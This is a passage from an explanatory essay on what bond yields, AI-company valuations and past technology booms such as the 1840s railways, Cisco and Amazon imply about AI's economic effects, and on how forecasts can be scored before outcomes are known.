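Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi dealt with this by estimating a separate effect for each day before and after a release, then adding up the effects of every release near a given date. They tested whether the result could be chance in two ways:

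- They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set.
- They kept the release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

With 15 trading days on either side, random dates rarely produced a fall as large as the real one. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.039, meaning chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. The shifting test gave a p-value of 0.080. With 30 days on either side, the p-values were 0.132 and 0.150, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant.

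Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad. They used the median forecast for the arrival of the first "general" AI system on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. That date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly around the 17, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 in the shorter window, but did not change significantly around the 13. The more the forecast moved, the more yields tended to move.

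The results held up when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one release, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. They got similar results at long maturities when they drew the random dates from days with other economic news, such as Federal Reserve meetings. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no lasting reaction in the same windows, so bond prices reflected something about these releases that these share prices didn't.

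Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, criticized the long windows because six weeks leaves time for unrelated news. They looked only at the three days centered on each AI release. They used four models to estimate the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, from bond prices. It rose by more than a percentage point on average from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it.

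Their method gives a result in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's and leaves much less room for other news to affect it. The result also undermines the idea that real rates rose because of growing belief in AI, though that belief could have spread gradually between releases. The asset manager PIMCO found the same pattern using 43 release days, including those of DeepSeek's models. Its *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* reports that a measure of long-run real rates had risen about one percentage point since January 2023 but had fallen about one percentage point in total on the release days.

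### What Andrews and Farboodi's model implies

Under the formula, a fall in yields could mean lower expected growth, more uncertainty, or a smaller chance that money will stop mattering. To separate these explanations, Andrews and Farboodi used real rates for periods starting ten years ahead. If releases made people more uncertain about long-run growth, rates should have fallen further for more distant years. They found that rates fell by about 0.098 points across all the years, with almost no extra fall for the more distant ones.

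With a γ of 2, that fall implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 percentage points. A mixture of the two is possible, but the second can't be the whole explanation. Extinction or abundance would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in the chance of either should affect both prices in the same proportion, but ordinary bonds gained more.

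The totals over 30 releases are hard to believe. On one reading, AI progress would have lowered expected growth by 1.47 points, most of a normal 2% rate. On the other, the yearly chance that investors assigned to extinction or abundance would have had to be at least 2.9% in 2022 to fall by as much as the total implies. That adds up to 59% over thirty years, and would by itself have pushed real rates well above the 1.6% that the market showed. The totals also leave out whatever investors learned on other days, which may have gone the other way.

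It's also odd that the surprises kept going the same way. Someone who bought a twenty-year bond before each release would have gained about 2% on average from a 0.1-point fall in yields. If traders had foreseen these gains, they would have bought earlier and the effect would have disappeared. Traders may not have known the release dates far enough ahead, or may have noticed the pattern only after Andrews and Farboodi published it in 2025.

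### Why might good news about AI lower rates?

Economists have proposed several explanations that don't require investors to expect less growth. They make different predictions:

| What good AI news might mean | Effect on real rates | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets richer faster | Rise | Forecasts of consumption rise |
| Shareholders gain while other people's incomes fall | Fall | Shares have to offer much higher returns than bonds |
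| Wealthy people gain and save most of it | Fall | Total saving rises |
| Faster growth improves public finances | Fall for government bonds | Insurance against a US default gets cheaper |
| Wealth will decide who controls AI | Rise before AI arrives | People accept lower profits on capital |

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modelled AI both raising and lowering interest rates. In his 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI can automate most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The gap between average returns on shares and bonds widens from 6 percentage points to more than 20. Andrews and Farboodi explain that people whose wages are at risk want safe savings, and that they may set the price of bonds while the owners of AI companies do most of the extra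 consuming.

Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), produces the opposite result. It assumes that AI redirects income from workers to the people who control AI systems, and that each household's share of those systems depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Owning capital then brings a claim on future AI labour as well as ordinary profits, so loans, which bring no such claim, have to pay more to attract savers. Before transformative AI exists, one-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for future AI labour. Real rates in 2026 were far lower, so investors either didn't expect such competition or expected it much later. Blockworks, a financial news site, quotes Maresca saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

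In the economist Ricardo Caballero's version, as Andrews and Farboodi summarize it, wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, they have more money to lend and rates fall. This could happen even if everyone else gets richer too, but Christensen and Rudebusch found no sign of it in saving rates. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in their original post and thought it would only dampen the rise in rates. They reasoned that if a small group became extremely wealthy, it would own most of the assets, and its members would also have little reason to save. The disagreement is about whether very rich people keep saving once they have more than they could spend.

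The government's finances offer a different explanation. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. By official estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue over ten years and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, including benefits. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in.

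They report that ten-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days across 17 releases. They estimate that investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 percentage points per release to produce this fall. A small amount of good news would therefore be enough to explain it, whereas Andrews and Farboodi's model needs much more bad news. Congress could undo the effect by cutting taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

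But if government debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell, so the effect wasn't specific to government debt. Christensen and Rudebusch add that safer debt would lower the compensation investors want for risk, but part of the fall they measured was in expected future rates. Better public finances may have contributed, but they probably weren't the whole cause.

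Björkegren's comparison of models that anyone can download with private models makes all of these explanations harder to judge. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the median private model and rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median downloadable one. Pooling the two kinds gives an effect close to zero. As far as he could tell, the difference wasn't caused by the models' quality or their distance from the best available model, and yields moved similarly around Chinese and other downloadable models.

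His result fits better with investors caring about who gets the gains than with faster growth making government debt safer, which should lower yields after both kinds of release. A private model enriches its developer's shareholders, who may save the money, while a downloadable one spreads the gains more widely, and companies may borrow to build their own systems around it. But he also found no real difference according to whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main refinement. With 47 releases, many of them a few weeks apart, it wouldn't be surprising if one of the two patterns were due to chance.

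Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the formula itself, arguing that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The formula assumes that extra money matters less as people get richer. This is plausible if growth means more of the same goods, but new goods can keep extra money valuable. If people expected AI to produce a $500,000 treatment in 2040 that added twenty healthy years to their lives, many would start saving more now. Andrews and Farboodi note that models with a growing variety of goods can combine rapid growth with flat or falling real rates.

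### Could traders correct a mispriced future in time?

Even if the formula is right, rates might be low because few investors have thought seriously about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues replied that anyone who has could profit by betting that rates will rise. If real rates rose by 3 percentage points, for example, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and someone who had sold it short would gain that amount. They estimated that if investors were underestimating AI, at least $1 trillion in profit was available in the US government bond market alone.

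Paul Christiano has made this bet. It would have made money, because the rise in real rates between the end of 2022 and August 2026 would have cut such a fund's price by roughly a quarter. But rates seem to have risen mostly for other reasons, so a profit would not show that he was right about AI. He could have made much more by buying shares in Nvidia, whose value rose about ninefold between the end of 2022 and December 2026. Investors who believe in rapid AI progress will usually prefer the bet that pays more, so their views affect AI shares more than bonds.

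Believers would also need a lot of money to move bond prices. Lustig, Kung and Paron put the market value of US government debt at about $32 trillion. To sell short even 1% of it, traders would have to borrow $320 billion of bonds, and they would lose money whenever rates fell for an unrelated reason. Many of the buyers, such as pension funds and foreign central banks, hold government bonds for reasons that have little to do with forecasting growth.

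Timing is a more serious problem, because the bet pays only if other investors come to agree while money is still useful. Yudkowsky made the same point about betting on a catastrophe. Winnings are also worth less if AI has already made everyone rich. Even a trader who is sure of being right therefore has limited reason to make the bet, since its largest payoffs come in the futures where money is least useful.

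Chow and colleagues answered that this explanation requires believing both that takeoff will be very sudden and that investors won't see it coming. Someone who expects several years of visibly accelerating growth first should still expect rates to rise during those years. They also pointed out that borrowing can be worthwhile even if nobody else changes their mind. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year. If you borrow $10 for a year at 0% interest, you expect to repay only $5, and borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. They suggested that philanthropists worried about AI should borrow now to pay for safety work.

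Few people can borrow much on those terms. Lenders want security or a regular income, and households pay higher interest rates than the government does. Borrowers who turn out to be wrong also still have to repay the debt. So a few people with strong views about AI can't raise interest rates much by borrowing either.

However, rates also depend on how much people save. If most people with savings came to expect riches or extinction within twenty years, they would put less into their pensions and spend more, and rates would rise even if no traders bet on it. Low real rates at the end of 2022 are therefore good evidence that most savers expected neither. They are weaker evidence about the best-informed people, who had little power to move rates and better ways to profit from their beliefs.

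## How well did past technology booms forecast what came later?

Nobody can yet compare the share prices and interest rates of 2026 with what happens in the 2030s. Older booms are easier to judge because the profits investors expected have had time to appear. Investors can be right that a technology will matter but wrong about how much money it will make, when it will do so, or which companies will keep the profits.

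### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and some lines were paying good dividends. Over the next five years, investors backed so many new lines that Parliament approved almost 10,000 more miles. An index of railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64% by October 1849, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

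Share buyers usually put down a small deposit, and the company called for the rest as building went on. Spending therefore peaked at £44 million in 1847, two years after share prices did. That was close to the national government's whole budget.

Investors in the railway boom published no forecast for the whole industry, so Odlyzko, a mathematician, worked one out from what the boom's supporters said. They expected at least 20,000 miles of railway within a few years, at about £20,000 a mile, or £400 million in total. They hoped for dividends of 10%, or £40 million a year, and expected running costs to use up 40% of revenue, so revenue would have to be about £67 million a year. Odlyzko's own estimate of the revenue they implicitly expected is about £60 million a year, ten times what the railways earned in 1845 and more than 10% of GDP.

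| | Mid-1840s | Hoped for by about 1850 | What happened by the 1850s | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles open | 2,400 | At least 20,000 | About 7,000 | About 24,000 (early 1920s) |
| Yearly revenue | £6m | About £60m | £15m (1852) | £109m (1905) |
| Yearly dividend | 5–6% | 10% | 2.8% (average, 1849–58) | – |

The new lines cost about 50% more to build than promoters had projected. Running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% below projections. A line expected to cost £100 and make a profit of £7 a year, about the return that promoters' own surveyors projected, would need annual revenue of £11.67. If revenue is 35% lower, running costs take half of it, and the line costs £150, the annual profit is £3.79, or 2.5% of the construction cost.

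*Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) estimates that railway shareholders received an average dividend of 2.8%. Government bonds paid about 3% at far less risk. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that had risen from £50 to £120 but were worth £20 by late 1849.

The railways did much better than their shareholders. By 1905 railway revenue was 6% of GDP, and the network eventually reached the size people had imagined in 1845. But revenue didn't reach £60 million until the 1870s, about 25 years late. Even at a discount rate of 5%, money that arrives 25 years late is worth less than a third as much. The boom may also have produced a worse network than planners would have. The historian William Quinn, quoted in Harford's *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), blames the boom for an inefficient design that still causes problems.

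Researchers disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have used public figures to show that the planned railway lines couldn't earn 10% on average. Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, made the key point in a widely read survey that October, but share prices didn't reach their lowest point for another three years.

Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, found no sign that railway shares were mispriced. He compared established railways with twenty large companies in other industries each week for 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. When he accounted only for current dividends and risk, railway shares were significantly more expensive for between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the method. When he also accounted for later dividend growth, the difference disappeared. Railway dividends rose from 4.3% of the shares' face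 value in early 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Share prices peaked almost two years before dividends did, so investors may have foreseen some of the decline.

Campbell's sample contains only railways that were already running when the boom began, but the wildest hopes were for lines not yet built. Both researchers could be right if investors priced the existing railways sensibly while paying far too much for new ones.

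### The internet boom

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen back to its 1996 level, according to *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009). It didn't regain its peak until 2015.

Before the crash, Greenwood and Jovanovic suggested in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* that the rise in share prices could be read as a forecast of faster growth in profits, output and productivity. Productivity growth did speed up, even while share prices were collapsing. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000, and 3.5% a year from the end of 2000 to the end of 2003, then slowed again later in the decade. But the profits of Nasdaq companies fell steeply in 2000 and 2001, so others were getting most of the benefit.

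Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, held a position in the dot-com boom similar to Nvidia's in the AI boom. Its value fell from over $500 billion in March 2000, when it was briefly the world's most valuable company, to about $60 billion in October 2002, according to Fortune (2026). In late 1999, its shares cost about 97 times the profit expected for the coming year, Parameter (2025) reports. Assuming a 10% discount rate and 2% annual growth after year ten, profit would have had to grow about 34% a year for ten years, or nineteenfold, to justify that price, but it roughly tripled.

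Cisco's sales fell in 2002 but grew over the long run, from about $19 billion in its 2000 fiscal year to about $57 billion in 2025. Its shares first closed above their 2000 record in December 2025, at $80.25. *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years* (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025) attributes the recovery largely to spending on AI.

Someone who bought Cisco shares at their peak in 2000 had their money back after 25 years, plus dividends worth about a fifth of what they had paid, but consumer prices had almost doubled. The company was worth about $320 billion in December 2025, less than at its peak, because it had bought back more than 40% of its shares since 2000.

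Amazon's shares fell by about 94% between December 1999 and the autumn of 2001, although its annual sales almost doubled from 1999 to 2001. The shares didn't regain their peak until October 2009, when Amazon was selling about 15 times as much as in 1999. At the end of 2025 they were worth about 43 times their 1999 peak, so someone who bought at that peak and never sold had earned about 15% a year. Much of Amazon's later profit came from renting out computers, a business it didn't have in 1999.

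Few buyers in 1999 could have known which company would do as well as Amazon. Harford mentions Pets.com and Webvan, two online retailers from the same boom that are now remembered as failures. Someone who put equal amounts into Amazon at its peak and three companies that became worthless would still have earned about 9.5% a year by the end of 2025, somewhat more than the US market as a whole.

### Can shares fall because a technology is succeeding?

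Pástor and Veronesi built a model in which the share prices of innovative companies rise and then fall even though investors use all their information correctly, so these crashes may not have been the result of mistakes. Nobody in the model knows how much a new technology will raise productivity. A few small companies try it first, and everyone watches their results before deciding whether the whole economy should adopt it.

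While only a few companies use a new technology, uncertainty about their growth makes their shares more valuable. Growth compounds, so a good surprise adds more than an equally large bad one takes away. Suppose a company's profits will grow at either 0% or 20% a year for ten years, with even odds. They will end up at either 1 or 6.2 times their current level, or 3.6 times on average. If growth were certain to be 10%, they would reach only 2.6 times. Investors can also spread their money across many companies, so they don't demand a higher return for taking this risk.

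When the whole economy is about to adopt the technology, the same uncertainty affects everyone's income, and spreading money around no longer helps. In the model, uncertainty changes the logarithm of the share price by one of two amounts:

- if the economy never adopts the technology: ½A²σ²
- if the economy adopts it now: ½A²(1 − 2γ)σ²

Here σ measures how unsure people are about the yearly productivity gain, and A is larger if the gain has more years to build up. γ is risk aversion, as in the interest-rate formula, and Pástor and Veronesi set it at 4. If σ is 2 percentage points and A is 19 (22 remaining years in their model), uncertainty raises the price by about 7.5% without adoption and lowers it by about 40% with immediate adoption, even though the company's expected profits are the same in both cases.

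Good news about the technology raises expected profits, but it also makes adoption more likely, which raises the return investors demand. Early on, the gain in expected profits matters more. Near adoption, the higher required return can matter more, and then shares fall on good news.

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors never expect a crash. A new technology in their simulations starts with only about a 2% chance of wide adoption. The rise and fall in stock prices appears when researchers look back at the few technologies that succeeded. As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi show that between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq went from moving about as much as the overall market to moving twice as much, as expected if internet risk was spreading to the whole economy.

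Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model using Pástor and Veronesi's code and found that the crash depends on a simplifying assumption that the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outcome from no adoption ever to immediate adoption, so the required return jumps. If the economy can adopt at any time, good news brings adoption forward gradually and share prices keep rising. Gutierrez and Ready could get a crash in this version only with settings they considered implausible.

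In a test of Pástor and Veronesi's theory against the internet crash, profits and prices fell together. The theory predicts that prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, so I think this is strong evidence that their mechanism didn't cause the crash of 2000.

The same test gives a less clear result for AI. Gutierrez and Ready found that AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. In the autumn of 2026, though, Nvidia lost almost half its value while its reported profit was still growing, which is closer to what the theory predicts. But investors had other reasons to sell, including the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, and they may have expected profits to fall later.

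Jeremy Greenwood, Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic explain a different pattern, in which share prices fall when a technology first appears. The total value of US shares dropped from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, according to NBER (2000). Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) argue in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* that investors already saw that computers would transform business and that established companies weren't ready to use them. In their account, the old firms' shares lost value right away, but new firms would only bring in the technology after the mid-1980s. Most of the new firms weren't on the stock market yet, and many didn't exist, including Microsoft (founded in 1975) and Apple (1976).

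For example, suppose old firms make $10 billion a year in profit and investors expect this to continue forever. At a 10% discount rate, the firms are worth $100 billion. If investors learn that new firms will take 60% of this profit from the eleventh year on, the value of the old firms falls to $77 billion at once. The stock market drops by 23% because of a technology that will make the economy more productive.

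Computing probably explains only part of the fall in the 1970s. Even if investors had expected new firms to take half of the old ones' profits immediately, share prices would have fallen by only 50%, but the value of shares relative to GDP fell by 60%. Oil prices also roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and inflation was high. But if the theory is even partly right, a falling stock market can be a sign that investors expect rapid technological change. The fall in software shares in February 2026 fits this pattern.

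### Nvidia before the AI boom

Nvidia's profits have grown so fast that its share prices from before ChatGPT can already be compared with what followed. The table shows what its market value implied at the start of each of three years, assuming the same 10% discount rate and 2% growth after year ten as for Cisco.

| Start of | Market value | Profit in the fiscal year about to end | Growth that justified the price | Fiscal 2026 profit at that growth rate |
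|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $81bn | $4.1bn | 8% a year | $7bn |
| 2021 | $323bn | $4.3bn | 26% a year | $14bn |
| 2023 | $360bn | $4.4bn | 28% a year | $9bn |

Nvidia made about $120 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. That was about 17 times what its 2019 price implied, 9 times what its 2021 price implied and 13 times what its 2023 price implied. To justify the 2023 price, Nvidia needed to make about $51 billion a year by the tenth year. It made more than that in the quarter to October 2026 alone.

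The gap remains even with a higher discount rate. If investors had demanded a 15% annual return at the start of 2023, Nvidia would have needed a profit of about $114 billion in fiscal 2033 to justify its valuation, a level it passed seven years early.

Another way to measure the shortfall is to calculate the most a buyer could have paid for Nvidia and still earned 10% a year up to 4 December 2026, when the company was worth about $3.35 trillion. Ignoring dividends and buybacks, that was about $1.6 trillion at the start of 2019, $1.9 trillion at the start of 2021 and $2.3 trillion at the start of 2023. Nvidia's actual market value was about 5%, 17% and 16% of those amounts. These figures depend on the December price, which was low relative to Nvidia's profit.

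Nvidia's value also fell by half just before the boom, from about $735 billion to $360 billion during 2022, as sales of gaming chips slumped. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of that year. Nvidia's valuation at the start of 2022 was a better forecast of what came later than its valuation at the end.

The prices may still have been reasonable when investors paid them. Nvidia's 2019 price would have been fair if the company had about a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $1.6 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. One company's success can't show whether that estimate was right.

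### Direction, size, timing and winners

Investors have been best at predicting whether an industry would grow. They expected railways, internet equipment and AI chips to become much bigger businesses, and all three did. Falling share prices were a much worse guide to later growth. Railway traffic and internet use kept growing while share prices crashed, and Nvidia's biggest growth came right after its shares had halved.

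Valuations in past booms were poor forecasts of the size of later revenue and profit, and they erred in both directions. Railway revenue in 1852 was a quarter of what investors had implicitly expected, and Cisco's profit grew threefold when it needed to grow nineteenfold to justify its share price. Nvidia's profit, however, was 9 to 17 times what its earlier share prices implied. Peterson calculated revenue of $1.32 trillion for OpenAI in 2036. If that is wrong by up to a factor of four, the true figure could be anywhere from about $330 billion to $5.3 trillion. AI investors may also understand the technology less well than railway investors did. Odlyzko told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

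Past valuations were no better at forecasting timing. Railway revenue reached the hoped-for level about 25 years late, while Nvidia's profits arrived years earlier than its share price had implied. A price doesn't specify when profits will arrive, so investors who were right about the eventual size of a market could still lose most of their money if it grew slowly.

Investors were also bad at choosing winners early on. In March 2000 Cisco was worth more than ten times as much as Amazon, but at the end of 2025 Amazon was worth about eight times as much as Cisco. At the start of 2019 Intel was worth about $214 billion, more than two and a half times as much as Nvidia. Investors corrected this mistake fairly quickly. By September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Nvidia was worth more than twice as much as Intel.

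All of these cases are famous, which biases the comparison. People remember the railway and internet booms partly because shares crashed, which makes investors look too optimistic, and partly because the technologies succeeded, which makes investors look good at recognizing important technologies. People study Nvidia because it succeeded, which makes investors look too cautious.

Booms that pay off are easier to forget. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, when investors put in a share of GDP equivalent to about $2 trillion in the United States. Share prices collapsed at first, but within a few years the lines were successful and investors had earned more than they would have from government bonds. Economists hardly wrote about this boom, although it was one reason investors were so confident in the 1840s.

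A fairer method is to look at every industry whose shares rose sharply, whatever happened next. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You did this for US industries since the 1920s in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more over the next two years. Price volatility, how often shares changed hands and how many new shares companies issued all helped predict which rises would end in a crash. The study tracked share prices, not sales or output, so it can't show how often the industries themselves grew after a boom.

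## How can a prediction be scored before its outcome is known?

Historians can grade the predictions of the railway promoters of 1845 against the revenue that railways later earned. Predictions made in 2021 about AI's effect on output in the 2030s have no outcome yet, but people's expectations in the meantime can help to grade them in two ways.

Until the outcome is known, a prediction can be scored against an expectation of that outcome, which should be as recent as possible. If someone predicted in 2021 that an industry would earn $100 billion in 2031, and well-informed people in 2026 expect $90 billion, the prediction looks good so far. A prediction can also be scored by whether it improved on what people expected the day it was made. The same prediction deserves little credit if the market already expected $100 billion in 2021, since anyone could have copied it. Later expectations would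 be an unfair baseline because they draw on information that wasn't available then.

### Scores that reward honesty

The simplest score for a forecast f of an outcome x is the squared error, (f − x)², where lower is better. If f is the probability of an event, x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and forecasters call the result a Brier score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, where higher is better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores −0.36, and someone who gave it 1% scores −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

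Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting their true beliefs. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. If the score were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, reporting 70% would average 0.42 and reporting 100% would average 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating.

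### A later expectation as a stand-in

Let p be what a better-informed person expects x to be at some later date. The error of the original forecast is the gap between f and p plus the gap between p and x, so:

(f − x)² = (f − p)² + 2(f − p)(p − x) + (p − x)²

If p is unbiased and takes account of everything known by then, including f, the gap p − x averages zero whatever f and p happen to be. The middle term therefore averages zero too:

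E(f − x)² = E(f − p)² + E(p − x)²

E is the average over all possible outcomes. The last term doesn't depend on f, so it's the same for every forecaster. Whoever is closest to p on average will also be closest to x on average, so a grader can rank the forecasters without waiting for the outcome.

For example, suppose x has a 40% chance of being 10 and is otherwise 0, so its true expectation is 4. A forecast of 2 has a squared error of 4 against that expectation, and a forecast of 8 has a squared error of 16. Against the outcome, their average squared errors are 28 and 40, each larger by 24. Scoring against a single outcome can be less reliable than scoring against a good estimate of the expectation. In the 40% of cases where x is 10, the forecast of 8 scores better, even though 2 was the better forecast.

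This depends on p being unbiased. If investors are too optimistic and the price implies 7 instead of 4, the forecast of 2 has an error of 25 and the forecast of 8 has an error of 1. The ranking flips once the signal passes 5, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Random noise in the signal does less harm, because it adds the same amount to everyone's average error as long as it's unrelated to their forecasts. But a forecaster who shares investors' mistakes, perhaps by extrapolating the same trend, will score too well because their forecast is wrong in the same direction as the signal.

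A grader who knows roughly how large the bias could be can still rank some forecasts. If the true expectation lies between half and twice the signal of 7, a forecast of 3 beats a forecast of 2 everywhere in that range, but the grader can't tell whether 2 beats 8.

### From a price to expected output

A share price reflects value to shareholders, so it has to be converted before it can be scored as a forecast of output. The conversion needs a discount rate to get from the price to expected profit, an estimate of the share of total benefit that companies capture as profit, and an estimate of how much of that profit comes out of other people's income. Each step can introduce enough bias to change the forecast's score.

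On Peterson's harsher assumptions, the spring 2026 valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic require about $697 billion of cash flow in year ten. Suppose one forecaster predicts that their products will bring benefits of $1 trillion a year by then, and another predicts $10 trillion. The valuations imply benefits of $3.5 trillion a year if the companies keep 20% of them, which is closer to the first forecast, but $7 trillion if they keep 10%, which is closer to the second.

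Squared errors in dollars depend mostly on the largest cases, so it's fairer to score forecasts of fast-growing quantities by comparing logarithms, which penalizes being three times too high and three times too low equally. But prices reflect the average outcome in dollars. If an industry's revenue is equally likely to be $100 billion or $1 trillion, the average is $550 billion, while the best forecast on a logarithmic scale is $316 billion. Using the $550 billion to grade forecasts on that scale favours those that are too high.

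### A price as the baseline to beat

Betting markets show how much a forecaster's disagreement with a price is worth. Suppose a market sells one contract that pays $1 if an event happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, at prices q and 1 − q. A bettor who thinks the chance is f, and wants their money to grow as fast as possible over many bets, should put a fraction f of it into the first contract and the rest into the other. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, published this result in 1956. The growth of the bettor's money, in logarithms, is then:

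- if the event happens: ln f − ln q
- if it doesn't: ln(1 − f) − ln(1 − q)

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells for 20 cents, and a bettor who thinks the chance is 40% stakes a quarter of their money on it. The bettor doubles their money if the event happens and loses a quarter of it if it doesn't. In both cases, the logarithm of the factor by which the money changes equals the bettor's logarithmic score minus the market's. Over a long series of similar bets, the money grows by about 11% per bet if 40% is the right probability and shrinks by about 9% per bet if the market's 20% is right.

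A bettor who agrees with the market always neither gains nor loses, however accurate the market is. Scoring investors in shares is harder because they expect a return for bearing risk even when they have no special knowledge, so a grader has to subtract what equally risky shares earned over the same period from their returns.

The bettor can also profit before the event. If the price rises from 20 to 50 cents, someone who started with $100 can sell and end up with $137.50. That profit depends on other investors' opinions, and the bettor keeps it even if those investors turn out to be wrong.

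### Paying forecasters when nobody can check the answer

Some questions never get an answer, such as how many people would have died under a policy that a government didn't adopt. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into independent groups and rewarding each person for predicting the median forecast of the other group. If people expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

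They first tested the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win $100 for good Brier scores. Another could win it for coming close to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. A control group could win $100 only by lottery. The researchers measured errors relative to the control group's average, with lower scores better:

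| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

In the experiment, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against the truth. It did slightly but significantly worse on a measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts instead of only the middle one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, points out that the experiment didn't quite test the proposed method, because participants predicted an expert panel's forecasts instead of one another's.

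In the second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change them. The teams' answers converged, and Karger and colleagues thought the resulting advice held up in hindsight. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since two groups can make the same mistake.

Karger and colleagues discuss several ways forecasters could agree without being right. If three people are asked how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win only if they agree, they can all answer zero without doing any research. Forecasters who expect the other group to be biased also have a reason to copy the bias. And someone with private information may ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have it. Large groups help with this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the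 information, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of them will.

Shared bias is the most serious of these problems for AI. If AI researchers and economists were scored on how well they predicted each other's growth forecasts, a researcher who expected explosive growth would do best by stating the economists' lower figure. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios that are hard to score in the ordinary way. They think it would be worthwhile even if it improved only forecasts that look one to five years ahead.

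### Correcting a biased stand-in

A grader who knows how often a signal is wrong can remove its bias. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, do this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a signal wrongly gives "yes" a fraction e₀ of the time when the truth is no, and wrongly gives "no" a fraction e₁ of the time when the truth is yes. Let S₁ and S₀ be the scores that a forecaster would get if the truth were yes or no. The corrected score is:

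- if the signal is yes: [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁)
- if the signal is no: [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁]/(1 − e₀ − e₁)

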